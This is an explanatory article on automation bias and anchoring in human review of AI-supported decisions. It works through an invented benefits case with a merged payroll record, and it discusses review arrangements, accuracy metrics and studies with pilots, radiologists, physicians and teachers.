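# Automation bias in human review of AI-supported decisions: why reviewers miss errors that begin in an initial assumption

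## What a human reviewer of an AI-supported decision is asked to do

In human review of AI-supported decisions, a person checks a computer system's output before an institution acts on it. The system, called a decision aid, supplies a recommendation, a score, an alert or a candidate, and may use machine learning or older automation. The reviewer can approve, correct or reject that output. Institutions rely on this review as a safeguard, and some laws require it, including the European Union's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk.

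Reviewers approve many wrong recommendations, partly because of two biases in judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first value or answer. Another cause is false information in the record, which can lead a reviewer who reasons well to approve the wrong recommendation.

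### A benefits claim, from record to approval

Ruth Novak works part-time, earns $900 a month and receives a housing benefit of $500 a month. People with an income above $2,000 a month cannot claim it. A second Ruth Novak, born on the same day, lives in another city and earns $2,300 a month in a warehouse. In March a clerk enters the warehouse's payroll return under the first woman's account number, so the first woman's file now shows two jobs and an income of $3,200 a month.

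In September the benefits agency runs a decision aid that compares declared income with recorded income. The aid finds a gap of $2,300 in Novak's claim and puts the claim near the top of the list, with a high risk score. It recommends stopping the benefit and recovering six months of payments, $3,000 in all.

A caseworker opens the file. Novak declared one job, but the file lists two. The wages total $3,200, which is over the limit. Six payments of $500 make $3,000, and the rule on undeclared earnings applies. The caseworker approves the decision, and the letter goes out the next morning.

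The caseworker correctly found that the conclusion follows from the file, but she did not test whether the file is right. The recommendation takes as given that both jobs belong to the same woman, which makes that claim a premise. A premise error is a false premise from which the later steps may follow correctly.

If the aid had instead multiplied six by 500 and got 3,500, or had applied last year's income limit, the caseworker would have had in front of her everything she needed to find the mistake. But the recommendation does not contain what she needs to find the merged record. She would have to get the original payroll return, with its own address and tax number, or phone the warehouse or Novak. Any of these would probably take longer than the whole check she did. Sometimes the file holds a clue, such as two home addresses 300 miles apart, but a reviewer who is thinking about income has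 no particular reason to look at addresses.

Records do get mixed up in this way. In *Beware the digital doppelganger*, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, described a man whose Medicare records became "intertwined" with another person's, and cited a 2011 government estimate that hundreds of pairs of Australians share a name and a date of birth. According to Kind, records usually become intertwined when staff add information to the wrong account or an outside provider submits a claim for the wrong customer. She found that the agency, Services Australia, had not taken reasonable steps between 2015 and 2021 to keep the man's information accurate, and awarded him $10,000. Information Age's *Man compensated $10,000 over digital doppelganger* reported that an agency spokesperson attributed the incidents to human error. The mistake can therefore be in the record before any AI system processes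 it, and a better model would not remove it.

### Where institutions place the reviewer

The agency in the invented case uses the simplest arrangement, in which a person must approve each case. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a gate, because nothing happens without the approval. Practitioners usually say the human is "in the loop". The reviewer needs to know the rules and the subject matter well enough to decide the case alone. She needs to see the evidence behind the recommendation as well as the score. She also needs enough time for every case, and the arrangement tends to fail for lack of it.

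In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with grading experience 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had already marked, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants also had a model solution. Most first regraded every answer and compared the marks, then concluded that this could not work and came to prefer checking a subset, such as the answers with zero or full points. Redoing every case uses up the time the AI system saved, and checking a subset lets the remaining cases through unread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that reviewers with a heavy caseload end up rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux would not count someone as an overseer if they click "approve" on everything without judging it.

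An agency can save much of that time if the system settles routine claims and people handle only the exceptions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, gives a welfare example much like Novak's. In it, an eligibility system should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income, or when a claimant's hardship is undocumented. The reviewer then sees fewer but harder cases. She needs to know about unusual circumstances as well as the standard rules and to see why the system referred the case, and she needs far more than a few minutes for it.

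This review happens only if the system refers the case to a person. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits and may have no mechanism for handing a case over. Novak's claim would probably reach a person because two figures in it conflict. If the clerk had instead attached the other woman's rent to the claim, and the sum looked ordinary, the system would have paid the wrong amount without any reviewer seeing the claim.

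Monitoring with a power to stop reverses the default, so the system acts unless somebody intervenes. The person is then a switch in Baum and Laux's terms, or a human "on the loop". The agency might send each letter after 48 hours unless a member of staff vetoes it. A monitor needs to know how the system normally operates and how it tends to go wrong. She also needs signals that arrive early enough for her to notice a problem, understand it and stop the action. Baum and Laux point out that emergency braking in an autonomous car leaves no time for this, so people can only adjust the settings beforehand. A weekly review of the logs comes too late to stop decisions already in force and can only change later ones.

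The monitor also needs permission to stop the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether operators can halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. A monitor with that power might well stop a faulty data import that merged thousands of records overnight, because the number of suspensions would jump. A single merged record would not change that number noticeably.

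Institutions also put several reviews in sequence. A supervisor might countersign every recovery above $2,500, and an auditor might later sample the supervisor's cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers of oversight. In its medical example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance over many patients, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. Each of these people looks at different information, unlike two officials who sign the same summary page. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS checklist therefore calls for independent oversight by more than one person and a procedure for settling disagreements.

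Each reviewer in a sequence needs to know what earlier reviewers checked and what they assumed, and needs access to the original evidence and time to use it. It must also be clear who is responsible for what. Gaube and colleagues analyzed a hiring process with two official overseers and identified a risk that responsibility would be so divided between them that neither would exercise it.

In all these arrangements the reviewer's task has several steps, and Gaube and colleagues list what each requires. The relevant information must be available to the reviewer, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to act, and some useful action must be feasible. The review by Novak's caseworker could fail at any of these steps. The payroll return may be in another department's system. The odd address may be on a screen she has no reason to open, or she may notice it and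 take it as another sign of concealment. She may also suspect the truth but lack the time to check it, because she has thirty more claims to close by five o'clock.

Giving reviewers the formal authority to override a system does not ensure that they can use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the right to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

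### Why overall accuracy can hide failure

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them is 95% accurate but catches none of the errors. Two other measures show this failure. The catch rate is the share of the aid's wrong outputs (here, 50) that reviewers correct or reject. The wrongful override rate is the share of the aid's correct outputs (here, 950) that reviewers reject or change for the worse. The table compares four invented reviewers, on the assumption that anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation then decides correctly.

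| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs overridden (of 950) | Right decisions (of 1,000) | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 950 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects one case in ten at random | 5 | 95 | 860 | 10% | 10% |
| Checks, and rejects readily | 30 | 60 | 920 | 60% | 6.3% |
| Checks, and rejects sparingly | 30 | 10 | 970 | 60% | 1.1% |

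The reviewer who checks and readily rejects recommendations catches 30 errors but is still less accurate than the one who approves everything without checking. In general, if *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *o* the wrongful override rate, then the share of right decisions is (1 − *w*)(1 − *o*) + *wc*. Approving everything gives 1 − *w*. Review improves on that only when *wc* is greater than (1 − *w*)*o*, which means that the reviewer catches more errors than she creates. With 5% of recommendations wrong, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the wrongful override rate. As the aid gets better, it becomes harder for a reviewer to raise accuracy, and accuracy becomes a weaker sign of whether she is checking.

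Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, which institutions often should not do. If the agency wrongly stops Novak's benefit, she may lose her home, while wrongly continuing someone else's only loses the agency some money until the next check. An agency that considers the first mistake worse might reasonably prefer the reviewer with 920 right decisions to the one with 950.

The catch rate alone would also mislead, since a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting everything. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design tests of how well people work with AI, therefore insist on measuring both rates together. They combine them with a formula from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise: *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful override rate), where *z* converts a proportion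 into a position on the normal curve. The random rejecter scores 0 because she cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The two reviewers who check score about 1.8 and 2.6.

Researchers more often use the terms over-reliance, for accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate, and the under-reliance rate is the wrongful override rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance.

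Outside a laboratory, the agency has no list of its 50 errors. It can count overrides, but the random rejecter overrides 100 cases and the readily rejecting checker 90, so the count barely distinguishes them. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%, which works for errors that an auditor can recognise. But an auditor who repeated the caseworker's check on Novak's file would record a correct approval, and the agency's measured catch rate would not change. To count premise errors, someone has to check evidence outside the file.

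### Where people now do this work

Governments increasingly use AI systems for the first look at a case and leave the decision to a person. Britain's welfare department is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review and says that staff will make every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI tools that flag possible problems in food-assistance cases. Ugale's *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes examiners in US federal agencies who act on AI-generated fraud scores. A radiologist may open a head scan on which a tool has already marked a suspected bleed, and Basque police officers and judges work with a score for the risk of severe partner violence. In war, the reviewer can be asked to approve a target, and the debate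 over autonomous weapons has long referred to humans "in" and "on" the loop. The role has spread furthest in software, where AI agents ask their own users for permission as they work and so make ordinary users overseers too, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't show how often users catch the harmful ones.

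## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and missing what was not flagged

Automation bias occurs when a person making a decision lets an automated aid's output replace her own search for and weighing of evidence. The bias can be present or absent whether the decision is right or wrong. For example, a caseworker who approves a recommendation after reading only the risk score, instead of the file, shows the bias even if the recommendation is right.

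Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice. Suppose the benefits agency's aid applies last year's income limit and recommends stopping a claim. The caseworker makes a commission error if she approves the recommendation despite a notice beside her screen showing the new limit. An omission error is missing a problem that the aid did not flag. Suppose a claimant writes in the comments box that his rent has halved, but the aid reads only the numbered fields and raises no alert. The caseworker makes an omission error if she passes the claim without looking at the comments.

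A reviewer who must approve every case can accept wrong advice or miss a problem that was not flagged. A monitor who steps in only when something seems wrong is mainly at risk of the second error, an omission error, because an alert is often what prompts her to look.

### Complacency, trust and over-reliance

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. It can occur even when the system makes no recommendations, as when an operator reads the logs once a shift although the system fails often enough to justify reading them every hour. Complacency and automation bias overlap in omission errors, where a person stops checking for problems because the aid is supposed to detect them.

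Trust is an attitude towards the aid, and people do not always act on it. In several of the experiments below, people followed a system they rated poorly. Researchers disagree about how much trust has to do with automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss one account of the bias as a mental shortcut and another as excessive trust.

Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one of several causes. The experiment *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance from how well students judge the system's competence. Ruth Novak's caseworker adds to the agency's over-reliance rate even though she checked the file. If the agency blamed automation bias, it would probably tell her to pay more attention, but that would not remove the other woman's wages from the file.

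### From the control room to the cockpit

Concern about automation bias is older than the term. In 1983 the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied operators of industrial processes, published "Ironies of Automation". She argued that engineers automate most of a job and leave people with whatever they could not automate, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and operators who only watch no longer practise the skills they need to take over. They therefore need more training than before, though their employers may well have expected them to need less. Bainbridge also saw that checking is difficult. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the operator cannot retrace its steps and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

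In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, began to measure how people respond when a computer is wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes one of the trials, in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could help them confirm an engine fire. When the experimenters then triggered a false fire message, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

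So the pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it, and some may not have noticed that they hadn't. In a simulator study reported in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If reviewers in offices do the same, a signed statement that someone checked the evidence is weak proof that they did. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this correlation after the fact, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

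### The 1999 experiment

The cockpit trials had no comparison group flying without the computer, so they could not show how many of the errors people would have made anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) included such a group in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design and gives the counts.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. In one quarter of the screen, they continuously followed a moving target with a joystick. In another, which showed a map, they pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point. In a third, they pressed a button when the needle on any of four gauges entered a red zone. A missed gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. The flights contained a total of 100 map and gauge events.

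For half the students, the last quarter of the screen showed messages from an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and recommend a response. The aid failed 12 times, giving no message for six events and an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always accurate. All of the students remembered afterwards that the gauges and map were always accurate.

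On the six events without a message, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them. (At one point Skitka's report gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the events the aid missed, but the averages imply 59%.)

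The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses and those without it averaged 83.7. Subtracting the group averages shows that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed.

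These students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

Aviation Today lists four explanations that the researchers considered: people prefer the least mental effort; they work less hard when they share a task, and may count the computer as a colleague; they feel less responsible for a shared task; and they may treat a computer as an authority that knows more than they do. The students' answers fit the responsibility explanation best. Skitka found that those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered after the flights, and someone who has just relied on an aid for an hour may well describe it that way.

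### The attentional account

Psychologists at first studied complacency and automation bias separately, treating complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a failure of judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

On this account, a person with several tasks has to divide her attention among them. She sees the result at once if she neglects a manual task, such as keeping an aircraft on course, but usually nothing happens if she doesn't check an aid that is nearly always right. She therefore moves attention from the aid to the manual work, and the longer nothing goes wrong, the more reason she has to keep it there. Psychologists call the resulting habit learned carelessness. When the aid finally fails, she is no longer looking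 where the failure would show. Her trust drops after a first failure and then slowly recovers.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated task for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

Attention directly explains omission errors, in which a reviewer misses a problem the aid did not flag. Commission errors, in which she follows wrong advice despite contradicting evidence, are harder to explain because they can happen in at least three ways. She may not look at the evidence, she may look at it without taking it in, or she may understand it but decide that the aid is more likely to be right. Attention can explain the first two, but it explains much less about the third.

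The 1999 experiment only partly supports the account. The students had a demanding manual task, as the account requires. But if the aid had freed attention for that task, the students who used it should have followed the moving target better than those who did not, and Skitka found no significant difference. The students who used the aid also did not report making less effort. They may have shifted their attention to something the experiment did not measure, or they may have looked at the gauges and still deferred to the aid.

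### Experiments with professionals and AI advice

The students in the 1999 study were amateurs playing a game, whereas Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in an experiment published in 2023. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

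These numbers measure how radiologists respond when a suggestion is wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often a real system misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses the mammography experiment alongside a Swedish screening trial of a working AI system with more than 100,000 women. In that trial, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. As with the students' aid, a tool can improve overall results even when its users miss most of its errors. Sánchez also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, a modern example of the omission error.

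Unlike a suggested rating, a language model's advice comes with a fluent argument for the answer. In a randomised trial, faulty advice from a language model pulled physicians' diagnoses towards the error. The physicians had training in AI literacy, so ignorance of the technology does not easily explain the result. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites the trial as a clear demonstration of automation bias with a state-of-the-art model. Sánchez is more cautious, and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or design-limited studies that cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

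Physicians do not always accept a model's advice. In another randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently left much of its good advice unused. An account of automation bias therefore has to allow for people accepting an aid's errors in one setting and passing over its correct answers in another.

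All these experiments show people following a machine's wrong advice, but people also follow wrong advice from colleagues, and the experiments don't compare the two. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made that comparison in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They sent 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise each, already marked five out of ten. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For half the teachers, the list implied a fair mark of eight, which made the five too harsh, and for the rest it implied a two, which made the five too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

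A teacher who left the harsh mark of five unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. On average, teachers ended 1.39 points from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had given the five, and 1.59 points when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

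The teachers therefore corrected a harsh AI mark less than a harsh human one, but this difference was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Even with the answer more or less in front of them, teachers removed only about half of the error in a colleague's mark. Most of the influence came from seeing any mark at all, which is closer to anchoring than to automation bias.

It is less clear why harshness should matter. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took a harsh AI grader to be competent, and their statistical analysis attributes over half the effect to perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's whether the grading was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so the ratings may partly be justifications of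 their marks. Attention is not an obvious explanation either, since the teachers had a single exercise and no competing task.

### Does experience protect reviewers?

Institutions often assume that senior reviewers are reliable. The mammography experiment offers some support for this, because very experienced radiologists caught more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that beginners did. The strongest test is probably a Swedish study of ear infections, because its participants first gave a diagnosis without help.

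Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 medical students and primary care physicians 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. The participants classified each photograph as a normal eardrum, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with invented probabilities presented as an AI's output. For three photographs, these probabilities pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy across all 21 rose from 64% to 75%, but on those three it fell from 41% to 25%.

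| Clinical experience | Participants | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong suggestion | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 20 |

In the study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced physicians lost 20 points after incorrect suggestions, the largest fall of the four groups. This suggests that the incorrect suggestions misled them, but the researchers conclude otherwise. Their conclusion appears to come from a ratio. They divided the number of correct first diagnoses that participants abandoned after a wrong suggestion by the number that participants kept, and they treated a result above 1 as a sign that the AI was misleading people. The most experienced group scored 0.9, which means they abandoned nine correct diagnoses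 for every ten they kept, or about 47% of their correct answers. The students scored 1.4, which means they abandoned about 58%.

Experience helped physicians mostly by giving them more correct initial answers, and much less by helping them keep those answers. The evidence on the senior group is limited, however, because 34 people looking at three photographs produced only 102 readings.

Among the Greek teachers, years in the job made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain. Neither seniority in a profession nor familiarity with AI seems to be a reliable defence. A reviewer is probably safest when she can reach a firm answer of her own about the particular case.

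### Why the rates differ so much

Reported rates of automation bias range from a few per cent to 80%, partly because researchers use different denominators. The ear study shows how much the choice of denominator matters, because Hedman and colleagues published a count for every combination of first answer, suggestion and final answer. Participants made 5,439 paired readings. The suggestion was wrong in 777 of them, and in 322 of those the participant's first diagnosis had been right. Participants abandoned their correct diagnosis in 174 of the 322 after seeing the wrong suggestion.

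Those 174 errors are 3% of all readings, 22% of the readings with a wrong suggestion, and 54% of the readings in which the suggestion was wrong and the participant's initial diagnosis was correct. Participants gave a wrong final answer in 75% of the readings with a wrong suggestion, including those in which their initial diagnosis was already wrong. Any of these four figures could be reported in a headline as the share of cases in which AI misled doctors.

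The 75% figure is the most comparable to those from the mammography experiment, but it includes many existing errors, because the three photographs were hard and participants had misdiagnosed them 59% of the time without AI. The radiologists never rated their mammograms unaided, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got wrong alone.

Having a first answer also helps to separate the aid's influence from ordinary inconsistency. In the ear study, when the suggestion agreed with a correct first diagnosis, participants still changed to a wrong one 9% of the time just from seeing the photograph again. Inconsistency of that size cannot explain the 54%, although the harder photographs would probably have produced more inconsistency.

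The table sets out how four of the experiments differ.

| Experiment | How often the aid was wrong | Evidence available for checking | Comparison | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 12 of 100 events | Accurate gauges and map on the same screen | A separate group without the aid | 35% of wrong instructions |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | The mammogram | Cases with correct suggestions | 20% (inexperienced), 46% (very experienced) |
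| Hedman and colleagues | 3 of 21 photographs | The photograph, for 30 seconds | The same person's unaided answer | 25% |
| Goulas and colleagues | The one mark shown | A list of right and wrong answers | The same mark with a human label | Not reported; about half of a harsh AI error removed |

On the attentional account, people should check less when the aid rarely fails. Researchers usually make failures fairly common because they need enough errors to count. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave radiographers feedback from a system that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of X-rays, and the radiographers' reported trust fell during the study. Reviewers using an aid for benefits decisions that is wrong once in 200 cases have far less reason to be suspicious, so they could catch a smaller share of errors than participants do in the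 laboratory.

Direct evidence on this is mixed. In a second experiment, Skitka put the same number of failures into four flights instead of eight. Students with the ordinary instructions followed 64% of the wrong instructions, almost the same as before, but omission errors across all the students fell to 31%. Laboratory participants also have little to lose, so a pilot with passengers, or a caseworker who expects an appeal, may take more care than a student earning course credit.

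The difficulty of checking has a less obvious effect than one might expect. The physicians had only the photographs, some of them ambiguous, so a doubtful physician had no second source to consult. The students in the 1999 study could settle any conflict by looking a few centimetres away, yet they still followed most of the wrong instructions. However, they were also steering, and a gauge event lasted ten seconds. Even nearby evidence can be hard to use if the reviewer has to interrupt another task to look at it.

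Asking for an unaided answer first may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A physician who has just recorded "normal" can compare the suggestion with her own view, and may defend that view. Novak's caseworker had not formed a view, because she saw the recommendation to stop the claim as soon as she opened it.

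## When following the machine is reasonable

Suppose Novak's caseworker had formed her own view of the claim before she saw the aid's recommendation, and the two disagreed. If the aid is right more often than she is, she will usually do better to follow it, even though she will then accept some of its errors. This is a serious objection to calling deference a bias. The physicians and radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions may have been following a sensible policy that failed in those cases.

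*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she defers to the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. The paper favours the strategy standard because the outcome standard depends on how the case turns out. Raees and Papangelis disagree, arguing that someone who accepts everything from a more accurate system is merely complying with it, and that appropriate reliance requires telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

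### The argument in numbers

For example, a caseworker might use an aid to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant's income is over the limit. The aid answers correctly 95% of the time and the caseworker 80%. Their errors are independent, so she is right 80% of the time whether or not the aid is. Over 1,000 claims, this gives the following counts.

| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong | Total |
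|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| Aid wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Because each claim has only two possible answers, the caseworker and the aid disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 230 times. The aid is right in 190 of those disagreements, or 83%. A caseworker who always defers to the aid gets 950 claims right but has a catch rate of zero. One who always keeps her own answer has a catch rate of 80% but gets only 800 claims right, because she corrects 40 of the aid's errors but adds 190 of her own.

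If the aid is right with probability *p* and the reviewer with probability *q*, the odds that the aid is right when they disagree are *p*/(1 − *p*) divided by *q*/(1 − *q*). With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.8, that is 19 divided by 4, or 4.75 to 1.

She could also investigate the 230 disagreements. If she reaches the right answer in a share *r* of them, she gets 760 + 230*r* claims right, which is better than deferring only if *r* is above 83%. Rereading the same file would probably not achieve that, but phoning the employer might. If she settled every disagreement correctly, she would get 990 claims right and miss only the ten that she and the aid both got wrong.

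The argument for always deferring is also an argument for removing the reviewer, since the agency would get the same 950 right decisions without her. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* discusses studies in which people could improve simply by following a more accurate AI, and raises the question of why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a person should be involved at all.

### What the argument assumes

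The 95% is the aid's average accuracy over all claims, but the caseworker has to decide one claim. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 files contain another person's wages, as Novak's does, and that the aid is wrong on all 20. If it is right on about 97% of the other files, its average is still 95%. An aid that is accurate on average can therefore be useless in the cases where its premise is false.

The caseworker will rarely know that a file is one of the 20, but she may see a clue. Suppose 40 files list two home addresses, 16 because the agency has merged two people's records and 24 because the claimant has moved. The aid is right on at most 24 of those 40 files, or 60%, so a caseworker who notices the two addresses should no longer rely on the 95%. If nothing she can reasonably check distinguishes one of the 20 from the other files, deferring is still her best policy, even though it lets the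 error through.

Her own 80% is an average too. She may have very good grounds for her answer on some claims, and if she is more than 95% likely to be right about one, she should override the aid.

Her errors and the aid's are also not independent in the merged files, because both read the same false wages. If she is wrong on all 20 and right on 80% of the rest, she disagrees with the aid on only 24 of the claims it gets wrong, instead of 40. The aid is then right in 89% of their disagreements, which strengthens the case for deferring to it. But both are wrong on 26 claims instead of 10, so their agreement is less reassuring.

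People and AI systems seem to share errors more on some tasks than on others. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer was right only 47% of the time. This suggests that cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. By contrast, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which people and AI systems made systematically different errors, so combining them helped.

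People may also read too much into agreement between an AI's sources. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more often, while seeing them disagree made no difference.

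Always deferring may also be the wrong policy if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that in all 230 disagreements the aid recommends stopping a benefit and the caseworker would continue it. Always following the aid would wrongly stop 40 benefits, and always overriding it would wrongly continue 190. If wrongly stopping a benefit does more than 4.75 times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, the caseworker should override the aid every time, even though the aid is right in 83% of these cases.

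Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that checking isn't worth the time it takes. If a 20-minute phone call settles a claim, calling about all 1,000 claims would take 333 hours and find 50 errors, or nearly seven hours per error. Calling about only the 230 disagreements would take 77 hours and find 40 errors, or about two hours per error. However, the caseworker must first read every file to know where she disagrees.

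An aid can reduce that work if it indicates which of its answers are doubtful. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records and calculated what share of audits a clinician would have to review to bring overall reliability to 76%. GPT-5.4 alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but reaching 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much review is needed to find the errors.

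### Evidence that people rely too little

In several large studies, people gave AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's estimates when they saw them, but their average accuracy did not improve.

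To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. They fitted this equation, in which the odds are those that the patient has the disease:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and her own reading (*b* = *d* = 1), and counts only what the AI's estimate adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI's evidence, about a quarter of its proper weight.

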